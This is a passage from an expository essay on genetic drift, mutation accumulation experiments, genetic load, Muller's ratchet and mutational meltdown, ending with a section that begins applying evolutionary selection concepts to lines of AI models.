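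This makes hidden damage less likely but does not exclude it, since nobody knows whether stress reliably exposes harmful mutations. *Abiotic stress does not magnify the deleterious effects of spontaneous mutations* (2015) reports that harmful mutations were no worse under stress in two other sets of worm lines exposed to heat, oxidative stress and salt. Chebib and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed, with some studies finding larger effects under stress and others smaller ones.

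Sequencing the lines' DNA gives a more direct view because it reveals mutations regardless of their effect on fitness. Konrad (2020), in *The rate and landscape of accumulating mutations in C. elegans*, reported that selection in the larger lines had strongly limited the accumulation of mutations in the DNA of mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and of duplications or deletions of whole genes. Small changes in the rest of the genome, such as single-letter substitutions, accumulated with no sign of selection in lines of any size.

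Konrad concluded that selection acts more weakly on small changes than on the other two kinds. Most small changes probably have little effect, but the comparison would miss a few harmful ones. Suppose each single-worm line had accumulated 100 small changes, three of them seriously harmful. If selection had removed all three from the larger lines, the totals would be 100 and 97, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

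One of the mitochondrial changes was probably not the result of drift alone. In one single-worm line, mitochondrial genomes missing 499 letters of the gene *ctb-1* had risen to 96% of the mitochondrial genomes in the worm. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* traces the history of this deletion. A worm contains many mitochondrial genomes, and "selfish" ones increase their share whether or not the worm benefits. Picking one worm per generation removes selection between worms but not competition among the mitochondrial genomes inside each worm.

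An earlier experiment suggests that many mutations are too mild for these tests to detect. In *Mutation accumulation in populations of varying size*, Estes, Phillips and colleagues (2004) used worms without a working copy of the DNA repair gene *msh-2*, which raised the mutation rate a hundredfold. All but the smallest populations still kept fairly high fitness, so here too the worst damage came from mutations that selection could remove easily. But the larger populations lost more fitness than expected from the estimated number and size of harmful mutations. Many mutations with small effects would explain the extra loss, though their combined effect might be measurable only when there are a hundred times as many of them. Estes and colleagues also found far more mutations in the DNA than the fitness tests implied, so many of them had no measurable effect in the laboratory.

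### Cells that died out, and mice

Brito, Guilherme and colleagues (2010), in *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena*, started 20 lines of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena thermophila* from a population descended from a single cell. Every 48 hours, or about 16 generations, they moved one random cell from each line to fresh food. Lines began dying almost at once, and all 20 were extinct within 16 transfers. In a parallel experiment, they moved about 1,000 cells every day instead, and no line died or measurably declined.

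The extinctions were apparently caused by random changes in chromosome copy number, since ordinary mutation would have been much too slow. The large nucleus that controls a *Tetrahymena* cell contains about 45 copies of each chromosome piece. It splits unevenly when the cell divides asexually, so daughter cells gain and lose copies at random. Brito and colleagues simulated this and matched the extinctions with about 1.5 copy-number changes per generation, each of which lowered fitness by 16%. They call these figures rough because more frequent, milder changes fitted about as well. A related species, *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, lost only two of 20 lines in the same period. By the team's own measurement, its cells carry around five times as many copies, so gaining or losing one probably matters less.

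Unlike most mutations, the loss of a copy is easily reversed, and some lines did recover for a while before dying. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how fast ordinary harmful mutations build up. But it shows the effect of population size very clearly, because cells in both treatments made the same errors when dividing and only the number transferred protected them.

Chebib and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind to use many separate lines of a mammal. They bred 55 lines of laboratory mice by mating brothers with sisters for 21 generations, which took about seven years. They also froze embryos at the start, revived them when the lines had reached generation 16, and raised the resulting control mice alongside the inbred mice.

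Litter size in the lines rose by 13.5% over the 21 generations, which without controls would have suggested that the mutations were beneficial. But control mice revived from frozen embryos had even larger litters, so conditions in the mouse house must have improved. The lines' litters were 3.6% smaller than the controls', a loss of about 0.2% per generation. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 11% to a slight gain, so the data are compatible with no loss. Body weight and tail length were clearly lower than in the controls, but by much less than they had fallen since the start. Tails shortened by 5.0% over the experiment but were only 1.1% shorter than the controls'.

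### Undoing the damage

If small population size caused the worms' loss of fitness, selection should restore it when they are returned to large populations. In *Rapid fitness recovery in mutationally degraded lines of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Estes and Lynch (2003) took lines that had been bred from a single worm per generation for many generations and kept them in large, competing populations. Mean fitness recovered fully in fewer than 80 generations, although some lines recovered only partly.

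Estes and Lynch present several lines of evidence that at least part of the recovery came from *compensatory* mutations, changes elsewhere in the genome that offset the harm. Estes, Phillips and Denver (2011) also attribute the recovery to new beneficial or compensatory mutations. The populations probably did not recover by reversing each harmful mutation. Compensation gives a population many more ways to recover than the reverse mutations described in the previous section, since a change in any of several genes may help.

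Farslow, Lipinski and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution*, began with much worse damage. They used a strain of *C. elegans* that has to mate, suppressed the same repair gene, *msh-2*, and bred each line from one female and two males in each of 50 generations. They then chose the five lines that had declined most, which had between 2 and 60 offspring, compared with an average of 464 for the ancestor. They divided each line into five large populations with normal DNA repair. After 150 generations, the descendants of one line matched the ancestor's productivity, those of another had reached 73% of it, and those of the other three were at 25% to 33%.

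In most of the 25 recovering populations, new duplications or deletions of genes became common. Eleven populations gained duplications that overlapped on the same chromosome, which is hard to explain by drift. But a control population that had never lost fitness also gained a duplication there, so some of these changes may have been adaptations to laboratory life rather than repairs.

### Programs that copy themselves

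In worm experiments, researchers infer fixation from the state of a line at a few moments. In *Avida*, a computer system for studying evolution, they can see each mutation as it happens and calculate its effect. Each digital organism is a short program that copies its own instructions, sometimes with errors. Programs that copy themselves in fewer steps leave more offspring, and each newborn program replaces a random member of the population. This random replacement resembles the Moran process and produces drift for the same reason.

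In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) let populations of 10 to 10,000 computer programs evolve for 250,000 generations, then examined the inserted instructions that had become fixed. In populations of fewer than 100, a large fraction of these insertions were slightly harmful. The typical population of more than 100 had fixed no slightly harmful insertions. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that small populations fix harmful variants that larger ones eliminate.

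The extra instructions were sometimes useful. Populations of ten evolved a median of four new abilities, while the median was zero for most larger sizes and one for populations of 1,000 and 10,000. These figures omit populations that died out. Of the 100 populations of ten, 47 died out after their programs had grown long and collected harmful mutations, but only one of the populations of 20 did, and none of 30 or more. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, small populations lost their advantage in evolving new abilities.

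In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) next tested whether small populations can adapt to drift. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 programs for 100,000 generations, all starting from the same 50-instruction program. At the end, the most common programs from the small populations were less fit than those from the large ones, with a median fitness of 1.85 against 2.05, where the ancestor's fitness is 1.

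The researchers then made all 1,250 possible single-instruction changes to each of these programs and calculated the effect of each change. The table gives the median shares, which need not add up to 100%.

| Effect of a single change | Programs from populations of 100 | Programs from populations of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| Neutral | 40% | 26% |
| Harmful, by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
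| Harmful, by 5% or more, but not lethal | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

Slightly harmful mutations, the kind that drift can fix, were almost three times as common in programs from large populations as in those from small ones. The average effect of a mutation was the same in both groups, so programs from small populations were not more resistant to mutations in general.

To see whether that protected them, LaBar and Adami used each program to start ten new populations of 50 individuals and ran them for 1,000 generations. At that size, the 1/N threshold is 2%, so many slightly harmful mutations should behave almost like neutral ones. Programs that had evolved in small populations lost a median of 1% of their fitness, while those from large populations lost 6%. Programs exposed to a larger number of slightly harmful mutations tended to lose more fitness. LaBar and Adami call resistance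 to this kind of decline *drift robustness*.

### Why small populations end up on different designs

LaBar and Adami compared programs of equal fitness from the histories of the two groups. At every fitness level they examined, programs from small populations had fewer possible mutations that were slightly harmful. The two groups had therefore taken different routes, and the difference was not just a result of small populations having made fewer small improvements that they could lose.

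Their explanation uses a model with two fitness peaks, meaning two genotypes that no single mutation can improve. The *drift-fragile* peak has fitness 1 + s, and a population reaches it from the starting type through two beneficial mutations that each add s/2. The *drift-robust* peak has a slightly lower fitness, 1 + s − ε, and a population reaches it through a single mutation of large effect. To move between the peaks, a population has to go back through the starting type.

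Most mutations are harmful, so they lower a population's fitness far more often than they raise it. A population has to overcome this imbalance twice to reach the fragile peak, but only once to reach the robust one. Large populations reach the fragile peak easily because they rarely lose improvements. Small populations repeatedly lose small improvements, so they spend more of their time on the robust peak.

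The calculation is a version of the long-run formula from the second section. If the fragile peak needs n small steps,

odds of the fragile peak against the robust one = κ^(n−1) × e^(2ε(N−1)).

Here κ is the share of mutations that are beneficial divided by their average benefit. The first factor is the mutation bias against the longer route, and the second is selection for the higher peak. The two balance at a critical population size,

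N_crit = 1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / (2ε).

Suppose that one mutation in 1,000 is beneficial, with an average benefit of 10%, so that κ = 0.01. If the robust peak is 1% lower than the fragile one, and the fragile one takes two steps to reach, the critical population size is about 231. A population of 100 is then about 14 times as likely to be on the robust peak as on the fragile one, while a population of 1,000 will almost always be on the fragile one. If the fragile peak takes five steps, the critical size rises to about 920. If it takes two steps but the robust peak is 5% lower, the critical size falls to about 47, because the robust peak has a larger fitness disadvantage.

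The model has only two peaks, so LaBar and Adami also tested the explanation in Avida. They ran another 100 populations of 100 programs in which the computer blocked every newborn less fit than its parent. Without harmful mutations, small populations don't lose improvements, so nothing should favor robust designs. These populations reached a median fitness of 2.05, and 19% of the possible mutations to their programs were slightly harmful, instead of 11%. When the researchers later put the programs into populations of 50 with harmful mutations allowed, the programs lost 5% of their fitness, almost as much as programs from large populations.

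This run also helps explain why the original small populations ended up less fit. The blocked populations were just as small but matched the median fitness of the large ones, so the shortfall must have come mostly from harmful mutations. LaBar and Adami had instead expected small populations to be less fit because they produce fewer beneficial mutations.

Drift robustness can evolve only if there are several fitness peaks, some with few slightly harmful mutations around them and others with many, and paths between them. LaBar and Adami chose their version of Avida for this reason. In the more usual version, programs also gain fitness by performing logical calculations, and mutations are rarely slightly harmful, so drift robustness could not have shown up. The experiment shows that drift robustness can evolve, but not that it is common in nature. LaBar and Adami suggest looking for it in RNA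 viruses and in bacteria that live inside insects, and mention evidence that proteins in *Buchnera*, one of the bacteria in Wernegreen's comparison, resist drift unusually well. If they are right, species whose populations have been small for a long time may accumulate fewer harmful changes than predicted by a formula that assumes the same mix of mutations in every species.

### Effects too small for the laboratory

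The mutations central to Ohta's theory are much milder than those that dominate these experiments. Keightley and colleagues estimated that each slightly harmful mutation in apes lowers fitness by less than about 0.01%. A line that fixed 50 such mutations would lose at most about 0.5% of its fitness. After seven years of breeding mice, researchers could not distinguish even a 3.6% loss from zero.

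A second problem with larger populations is that fixation takes longer. In a diploid population, a neutral variant takes an average of about 4Ne generations to become fixed, which is the reciprocal of the threshold. An experiment that lasts T generations can therefore follow fixation only in populations whose threshold is above roughly 1/T, or about 0.25% for the 409 generations of the worm experiment. To study mutations with an effect of 0.005%, researchers would need about 10,000 worms, and a single neutral variant would take an average of 20,000 generations to become fixed, which is more than 200 years at four days per generation.

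## How much fitness can a population lose this way, and what stops the loss?

A mutation that lowers fitness by 0.005% is too mild for a laboratory experiment to follow and does almost no harm alone, but a species can fix a great many of them, so the total harm could be large. Biologists express the total as *genetic load*, the proportion by which a population's average fitness falls short of that of the best possible type. If the best type would leave 100 offspring for every 80 that the average individual leaves, the load is 20%. Whitlock and Bürger (2004), in *Fixation of New Mutations in Small Populations*, distinguish between *mutation load*, which comes from harmful variants that only some individuals carry, and *drift load*, which comes from harmful variants that have become fixed.

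### The load in a large population

In 1937, J. B. S. Haldane showed that the load of a very large population depends on how often harmful mutations arise, but not on how harmful each one is. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per newborn, and let W be the population's average fitness, where an individual with no harmful mutations has fitness 1.

Suppose that a large asexual population has reached a balance, so that the share of mutation-free individuals stays constant. Each of them leaves 1/W times as many offspring as the average individual. Mutations strike newborns at random, so a fraction e^−U of those offspring escape any new ones. If U is 1, for example, 37% escape. The share of mutation-free individuals stays constant only if their extra offspring exactly make up for those that acquire a mutation:

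(1/W) × e^−U = 1, so W = e^−U.

In this calculation, the loss of fitness does not depend on how harmful a mutation is, because selection removes more harmful mutations faster and so keeps them rarer. If a variant arises in one newborn in 100,000 and lowers fitness by 10%, it settles at a frequency of about one in 10,000. If it lowers fitness by 1%, it settles at about one in 1,000. Either way, the population loses one part in 100,000 of its average fitness. The result also holds approximately for sexual populations, provided that the effects of different genes are independent.

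U is high in humans. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* uses an estimate of 2.2, which gives an average fitness of e^−2.2, or about 11%. If the 89% loss came from early deaths, each adult would need about nine offspring to leave one survivor, or about 18 per woman. Women have far fewer children than that, so some part of this reasoning must fail for humans.

### Why mild mutations cost more in small populations

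Haldane's balance assumes that selection keeps every harmful variant rare. In a small population, drift can fix one, lowering the fitness of every member. In 1963, Motoo Kimura, Takeo Maruyama and James Crow argued that the load from mildly harmful mutations is inversely proportional to population size, according to Lynch and Gabriel's *Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations* (1990).

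The long-run formula for a site with two possible states shows why. The table assumes a haploid population of 1,000 and equal mutation rates in both directions.

| Disadvantage of the worse state (s) | S | Share of time in the worse state | Average loss of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 48% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 27% | 0.027% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 0.00004% |

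The average fitness loss at a site is greatest, at 0.027%, when the worse variant has a disadvantage of about 0.1%. Milder mutations become fixed more often but do little harm, and more severe ones almost never become fixed. In a very large population, the average loss would equal only the site's mutation rate, about one in 100 million for a single letter of human DNA, which is more than 20,000 times smaller. If the worse variant could never mutate back, the site would eventually reduce fitness by the variant's full disadvantage.

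The calculation is similar for new mutations. Whitlock and Bürger report that in a diploid population, mutations with s near 0.4/Ne do the greatest total damage, where s is the cost of a single copy. With an Ne of 100, that cost is 0.4%. A mutation with this cost becomes fixed about 41% as often as a neutral one. Ohta and Kimura (1971), in *Genetic Load Due to Mutations with Very Small Effects*, also singled out mutations with selection coefficients of about 1/Ne.

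### Muller's ratchet

Asexual populations have a further problem, which the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964. An asexual parent passes on all of its harmful mutations, and its offspring may acquire more. A descendant can have fewer than its ancestor only if a rare mutation exactly reverses an earlier one.

The individuals with the fewest harmful mutations form a population's best class. Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993), in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, put its share of the population at about e^(−U(1−s)/s), where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation and s is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness. In a population of 1,000 with U = 0.5 and mutations that each reduce fitness by 10%, the best class has about 11 members. Eventually, all of them will fail to reproduce in the same generation, or all their offspring will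 acquire mutations. The class with one more mutation then becomes the best class, grows to about the same size, and is just as likely to be lost. Biologists call this process *Muller's ratchet* because it goes in only one direction, and they call each loss of the best class a "click". If each mutation reduces fitness by 5% instead, the formula predicts fewer than one member in the best class of a population of 1,000, so the ratchet clicks almost continuously.

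Sex can reverse a click. Suppose that every individual carries one harmful mutation, but half carry it in one gene and half in another, on a different chromosome. When the two kinds mate, about a quarter of the eggs and sperm their offspring produce will carry neither mutation, so recombination rebuilds the class that the population lost. Recombination cannot remove a mutation once every copy of the gene in the population has it, so sexual populations still accumulate drift load, though usually much more slowly than asexual ones.

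The worm *C. elegans* nearly always fertilises itself, which leaves recombination little to reshuffle. In *On the potential for extinction by Muller's Ratchet in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Loewe and Cutter (2008) calculated that a purely self-fertilising lineage would die out in less than 10,000 years if each set of genes gained 0.5 mildly harmful mutations per generation and each mutation reduced fitness by between about 0.03% and 9%. But the species separated from its nearest outcrossing relatives about 18 million years ago.

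Loewe and Cutter think the most likely explanation is that the worm only recently began to fertilise itself almost exclusively. Occasional mating could also have helped, but in earlier simulations by other researchers, mating with another individual less than 1% of the time did little to slow the ratchet. Helpful mutations, which the calculation omits, might also have repaired some of the damage.

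### From ratchet to meltdown

Most early models of the ratchet kept population size constant however unfit the population became. Lynch and Gabriel instead let it change. In their simulations, each newborn's chance of survival falls with every mutation it carries, the survivors reproduce, and the environment has room for at most K newborns. As mutations accumulate, fewer individuals survive to breed, which strengthens drift. Harmful mutations then accumulate faster, and fitness falls further. Lynch and Gabriel called this feedback a *mutational meltdown*.

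In one example, an asexual population has room for 32 newborns, and parents have enough offspring to fill every place. Each newborn acquires 0.6 harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowers survival by 2.5%. Selection slows the accumulation by only about a quarter, to 0.45 mutations per generation. After roughly 120 generations, the average individual has about 55 mutations and a 25% chance of surviving. Such populations then begin to die out, and nearly all are gone within another 150 generations. Once survival has fallen to 5%, the chance that all 32 newborns die is 19% per generation.

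Extinction times varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 13% of the mean. A population with plenty of surplus offspring can lose most of its fitness without shrinking much, so it is hard to tell from its size that extinction is approaching.

Gabriel and colleagues later found that mutations of intermediate severity lead to extinction soonest. In a population of eight where one newborn in 100 acquires a mutation, the average time to extinction was about 5,600 generations if each mutation reduced fitness by 1%, 1,300 if it reduced fitness by 10%, and 20,800 if it reduced fitness by 46%. Very mild mutations do little damage, and selection removes very severe ones before they can accumulate. Imperfect DNA repair that turns a lethal mutation into a mildly harmful one saves the individual, but it may therefore cause an asexual lineage to go extinct sooner.

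Russell Lande in 1994, and Lynch, John Conery and Reinhard Bürger in 1995, found that sexual populations with an effective size (Ne) in the hundreds could die out from meltdown within a few hundred or a few thousand generations. Lynch and Gabriel had been too optimistic in 1990 when they concluded that meltdown practically disappears in sexual populations once Ne exceeds "a dozen or so". They had simulated sexual populations of at most eight, because larger ones took too long to die out.

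In their argument, extinction is the end of a long decline. Each generation, fixed mutations lower average fitness by a small fraction, and the population can no longer replace itself once it has used up its surplus of offspring. The next table applies Whitlock and Bürger's formulas, assuming that each individual could replace itself ten times over with plenty of room and that each newborn acquires one harmful mutation on average.

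| Ne | Generations to extinction if every mutation costs 1% | Generations to extinction if costs vary around an average of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 740 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 3,100 | 2,800 |
| 200 | 86,000 | 8,400 |
| 400 | 130 million | 29,000 |

The third column assumes that mutation effects follow an exponential distribution, with many small effects and a few large ones. If every mutation lowers fitness by 1%, a population of 400 is practically safe, because selection removes all such mutations. If the effects vary, some mutations are always mild enough to become fixed, and the time to extinction grows only with the square of Ne. Because Ne is often a tenth of the head count or less, Whitlock and Bürger concluded that a population must number in the thousands or tens of thousands to last more than a few hundred generations. All these figures leave out helpful mutations.

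### Why have we not died 100 times over?

If selection cannot remove the mildest mutations, even large sexual populations should decline. Alexey Kondrashov asked in the title of a 1995 paper why we have "not died 100 times over". He calculated that reverse mutations would eventually halt the decline, but that a typical vertebrate would by then carry about 100 *lethal equivalents*. One lethal equivalent is a set of mutations whose fitness reductions add up to 100%, so ten million mutations that each reduce fitness by 0.001% would make up 100 of them. Average fitness would be e^−100 of a mutation-free individual's, or about four in 10^44.

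The comparison of apes and rodents suggests a smaller but still alarming load. Keightley and colleagues estimated that humans carry 140,000 extra harmful mutations. If each reduced fitness by 0.01%, the upper limit, the total would be 14 lethal equivalents, and our fitness would be less than a millionth of that of an ape without these mutations. If each reduced fitness by a tenth as much, ours would be about 25% of that ape's.

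#### Nobody competes with a perfect rival

One reply is that selection acts on relative fitness. If all four shops on the street have the off-putting green awning, the load is 10% compared with red awnings, but there are no red awnings left to compete with. Newcomers still have to copy one of the four shops, so the street stays full.

This answers most of Haldane's version of the puzzle. With U = 2.2 and mutations that cost 1% each, the average person would have about 220 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of about 15. Somebody with 30 fewer would be only about 35% fitter. Differences of that size are enough for selection to hold the load steady, so no woman has to have 18 children. That figure is for a mutation-free woman, who would practically never exist.

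Biologists distinguish *soft selection*, where individuals compete for a limited number of places, from *hard selection*, where a harmful mutation kills or sterilises its carriers whatever their rivals are like. Under soft selection, the deaths that mutations cause replace deaths that a shortage of food or space would have caused anyway. Soft selection offers less protection against drift load, because a mutation that makes animals less able to survive cold reduces their numbers even if they all have it.

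Abu Awad, Gallina and colleagues (2014), in *The Interaction between Selection, Demography and Selfing*, argue that the evidence favours hard selection, in which a population does not fully make up for the deaths that selection causes. In their model, fitness affects population size, and some initially large populations die out because of harmful mutations that have not become fixed. High mutation rates and low reproductive rates both make this more likely.

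Whitlock and Bürger describe a case between the two. A variant that makes males worse at attracting mates is at a strong disadvantage while other males lack it. If it does become fixed, the females still mate and the population has as many young as before. Many mutations lower both mating success and the number of young. Suppose a mutation reduces the number of young by 1% and success in competing for mates by another 1%. In a diploid population with an Ne of 100, the mating disadvantage makes the mutation about 28 times less likely to become fixed. If it does become fixed, the population still has only 1% fewer young.

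#### Harmful mutations that compound one another

Another reply is that mutations may not act independently. If each additional mutation does more harm than the last, the individuals with the most mutations die, and each death removes many mutations at once. In the extreme case, called *truncation selection*, every individual with more than a certain number of mutations fails to reproduce. *The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors* describes this as a way to keep the load down.

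Suppose that people carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that each newborn adds 2.2. If the 12% with the most mutations left no children, the average among the remaining parents would fall by about 2.2. That would cancel the new mutations with 12% of each generation leaving no children, instead of 89%. Recombination would have to keep restoring the spread in mutation number between individuals.

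However, the evidence that mutations usually compound is weak. Experiments have found compounding between some pairs of genes but not others, and Whitlock and Bürger doubt that the average effect is large. They also think that even strong compounding would hardly change how long a sexual population lasts while drift is fixing harmful mutations. Truncation works on differences between individuals, and a fixed mutation creates none because every individual carries it. Compounding may therefore solve Haldane's problem but not Kondrashov's.

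#### Rarer but larger improvements

Most meltdown models omit helpful mutations because they are so rare, and the most convincing reply to these models is to include them. A helpful mutation can have a much larger effect than the harmful ones that drift fixes. One that raises fitness by 0.5% offsets 50 that each lower it by 0.01%, and selection helps it spread. Michael Whitlock showed in 2000 that when helpful mutations are included, there is a critical population size above which the gains in fitness outweigh the losses.

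Whitlock, Griswold and Peters (2003), in *Compensating for the meltdown*, explain the calculation. Let D and B be the numbers of new harmful and helpful mutations per newborn, and let d and b be their average effects in a single copy. If both kinds of effect follow exponential distributions, the population gains about 8 × B × Ne × b² in fitness per generation from helpful mutations and loses about D/(8 × Ne² × d) to harmful ones. The gain rises with population size because more helpful mutations arise, and the loss falls because selection removes more of the harmful ones. The two are equal when

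Ne³ = (D/B) / (64 × b² × d).

With 1,000 harmful mutations for each helpful one, and an average effect of 2% for both kinds, the critical Ne is 125. With 10,000 harmful mutations for each helpful one, it rises only to about 270, because it grows with the cube root of that ratio. Effect sizes matter more. At the original ratio, average effects of 0.2% give a critical Ne of 1,250. Whitlock and colleagues thought the true figure was probably in the hundreds, which would mean a head count in the thousands.

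The critical size may be lower still, because a damaged organism is easier to improve than an intact one. After researchers fixed a mutation that reduced a virus's fitness by about 90%, even populations with an Ne of 60 regained some of the loss in steps, apparently through changes at other sites. Some theorists argue that if every mutation shifts a trait such as body size away from its best value, a later mutation in any of many genes can shift it back. One model of this kind gives a load of about d/(d + 4Ne), where d now stands for the number of traits. With 100 traits, the load is 20% when Ne is 100 and 0.25% when Ne is 10,000, and fitness then stays steady instead of falling without limit.

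The two models differ in how much of the damage can be offset by mutations elsewhere in the genome. Whitlock and colleagues doubt that all of it can, since a mutation that makes an enzyme less efficient, for example, may do harm that no other mutation can offset. They also point out that nobody knows how to count an organism's traits.

### How large is large enough?

Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) recalculated the critical population size in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, using a distribution of harmful effects estimated from human DNA. They assumed two harmful mutations per newborn, 1,000 harmful mutations for every helpful one, and an average benefit of 0.1% per copy. (One sentence in the paper gives the ratio as 100, but its figures and formula match 1,000.) The critical size was about 3,700. It rose to about 4,700 if the environment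 was also changing slowly enough that, without new adaptation, fitness would fall by 10% over roughly 6,000 generations.

These figures are for a Moran population, where drift is twice as strong, so 3,700 corresponds to about 1,800 in a Wright–Fisher population. That is still well above the Ne of 500 that conservationists have traditionally considered enough for the long term. *Challenges in quantifying genome erosion for conservation* (Bosse and van Loon, 2022) says this rule needs revising.

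When a population shrinks, drift fixes more harmful mutations (meltdown) and fewer helpful ones arise. Mawass and colleagues call this shortage of helpful mutations *mutational drought*. They compared how much each process changes when a population at the critical size becomes slightly smaller. In a constant environment, the change in drought was 85% as large as the change in meltdown.

We can derive this 85% figure by hand. The fitness gain from helpful mutations is proportional to N, while the loss from harmful ones falls roughly as 1/N^1.17, where the extra 0.17 reflects the shape of the distribution of harmful effects. Gain and loss are equal at the critical size, so a 1% fall in N from there reduces the gain by 1% and increases the loss by about 1.17% of the same amount. The reduction in gain is therefore about 85% (1/1.17) as large as the increase in loss.

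When the environment changes, helpful mutations must also make up for the change, so the gain from them at the critical size is larger and its decline matters more. Drought became the more important effect once environmental change reduced fitness about a fifth as much as harmful fixations did. The paper's title therefore applies only to changing environments, which are described in the paper as more realistic than constant ones. Harmful mutations also weaken selection on other mutations, including those on different chromosomes. Allowing for this raised the critical size in a constant environment from 3,700 to about 4,600, and the ratio from 85% to 92%.

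The critical size does not predict when a population will die out. Fixation takes thousands of generations in populations this large, so a species could be well below the threshold for a very long time before anybody noticed. The model also assumes a constant rate of helpful mutations, although they probably become more common as fitness falls.

If the balance holds in humans, our species has fixed many slightly harmful mutations and offset them with fewer beneficial ones that had larger effects. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated this with two to ten harmful mutations per newborn. The population persisted, but it adapted to a changing environment 13% to 55% more slowly because so much of its adaptation only offset the damage.

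### Two islets of lizards

Much of the load in wild populations is hidden, because most harmful mutations are at least partly *recessive*. One copy does little harm if the other copy of the gene works. Biologists call the harm from mutations present in two copies the *realised load*, and the potential harm from those present in one copy the *masked load*.

When a population declines, harmful recessive variants that individuals mostly carried in single copies can become fixed, so that everyone carries two. Suppose that each of 1,000 genes has a fully recessive harmful variant that makes up 5% of the gene's copies. In a large population, one individual in 400 has two copies of any given variant, so the average individual has two copies at 2.5 of the genes. If the population then shrinks and stays small until each variant is either lost or fixed, drift fixes about 50 of the 1,000. Each individual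 carries about as many harmful copies as the average individual did before, but now has two copies at 50 genes and one copy at none.

Gabrielli, Benazzo and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between genomic variation and genetic load*, measured both kinds of load in lizards off southern Italy. About 100 Aeolian wall lizards live on La Canna, a rock stack 70 metres high, and 500 to 700 live on the islet of Strombolicchio. Rising seas probably cut both off from larger islands 7,000 to 10,000 years ago. The researchers compared these lizards with the abundant Sicilian wall lizard, a sister species. They sequenced ten animals from each group and identified mutations likely to be harmful by their effects on proteins and by how rarely the same sites have changed in other species.

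| | La Canna | Strombolicchio | Sicilian wall lizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic variation, relative to La Canna | 1 | 40 | 1,400 |
| Share of the genome in long stretches with two identical copies | 98% | 48% | about 0% |
| Realised load, relative to the Sicilian species | about 2 | about 2 | 1 |

In the lizards on La Canna, the two copies of the genome differ at only about one site in 300,000, the lowest figure recorded in a wild eukaryote. Both islet populations had 30 to 900 times less masked load than the Sicilian lizards, but about twice the realised load. Besides this conversion of masked load into realised load, selection had apparently removed some of the worst mutations after inbreeding exposed them, a process called *purging*. Mutations likely to be severe had fallen in number by 7% to 10% on the islets, compared with 4% to 5% for silent changes.

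The realised load was no higher on La Canna than on Strombolicchio, although La Canna has far fewer lizards. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that both populations may be near the highest load that lizards can survive in such simple surroundings, and that populations on other islets exceeded this limit and died out. But the two populations split from a common ancestral population about 14,000 years ago, and both may have inherited much of their load from it. We also cannot tell from two surviving populations where a limit lies. The researchers counted mutations but did not measure survival or reproduction, so a doubled count does not mean that fitness has halved.

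### Help from outside

The quickest way to reduce realised load is to bring in mates from elsewhere, which conservationists call *genetic rescue*. Two isolated populations have usually fixed harmful variants in different genes. When they interbreed, their offspring get a working copy of each gene from one parent or the other, which masks the realised load.

Suppose that each population has fixed 50 fully recessive mutations, in different genes, and that each mutation lowers fitness by 2%. Both populations then have a fitness of 36%. The offspring of a cross between them have a fitness of 100%, because they carry only one copy of each mutation. If these offspring mate with one another, a quarter of their young will have two harmful copies of any given gene, and average fitness falls to about 61%, still much higher than the original 36%. Selection can now act on both versions of each gene,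 and recombination can bring the working copies together over the following generations, which neither population could have done alone.

Migrants also bring their own masked load. The Sicilian lizards' load does them little harm because an animal seldom inherits the same rare variant from both parents. In a small population, the migrants' descendants would soon mate with relatives, and many of those variants would appear in two copies. Mawass and colleagues point to simulations in which a steady supply of migrants from other small populations was safer, because purging had already removed their worst recessive mutations. Such migration has occurred naturally among Florida scrub-jays.

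One argument against giving up on migrants altogether is that isolation also cuts a small population off from helpful variants that arise elsewhere. But a large inflow from a different environment can overwhelm the population's adaptations to local conditions. Nobody yet knows how much migration it takes to prevent a shortage of helpful variants, known as mutational drought.

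## Are less safe AI models at a disadvantage in the first place?

Biologists can usually assume that a mutation that breaks a protein is bad for its carrier, but whether being less safe puts an AI model at a disadvantage is an open question. A line of models may spread because it is less safe, for instance because it costs less to build or refuses fewer requests. Ordinary selection would then explain its success, with little role for chance. Chance matters only if being less safe makes a line of models reproduce less, so we first need to know what reproduction means for a model and who decides which models reproduce.

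### The model as an organism

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats the whole trained model as the organism. Training corresponds to an animal's development before birth, and evolution happens between one finished model and the next. A model reproduces when a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further for some purpose), distils it (trains another model on its outputs) or builds the next generation from it. Successors may inherit its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or its architecture, data and training recipe. Changes to any of these are mutations. Laboratories also borrow each other's methods, much as bacteria pick up genes from bacteria that are not their parents. Fitness is the rate at which developers keep, copy and build on a model, which Dalla Riva assumes to rise with the model's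 success in use.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) instead count as one individual a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is all the copies that share a policy for how to behave. Each copy brings in revenue and attention, which help fund more copies. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. If a company doubles its data centres but keeps the same model, Dalla Riva would still count one organism, while Lo and Zhao would say that the lineage had doubled. The two methods should usually give the same answer about which models selection favours, because the revenue that pays for more copies also pays for successors.

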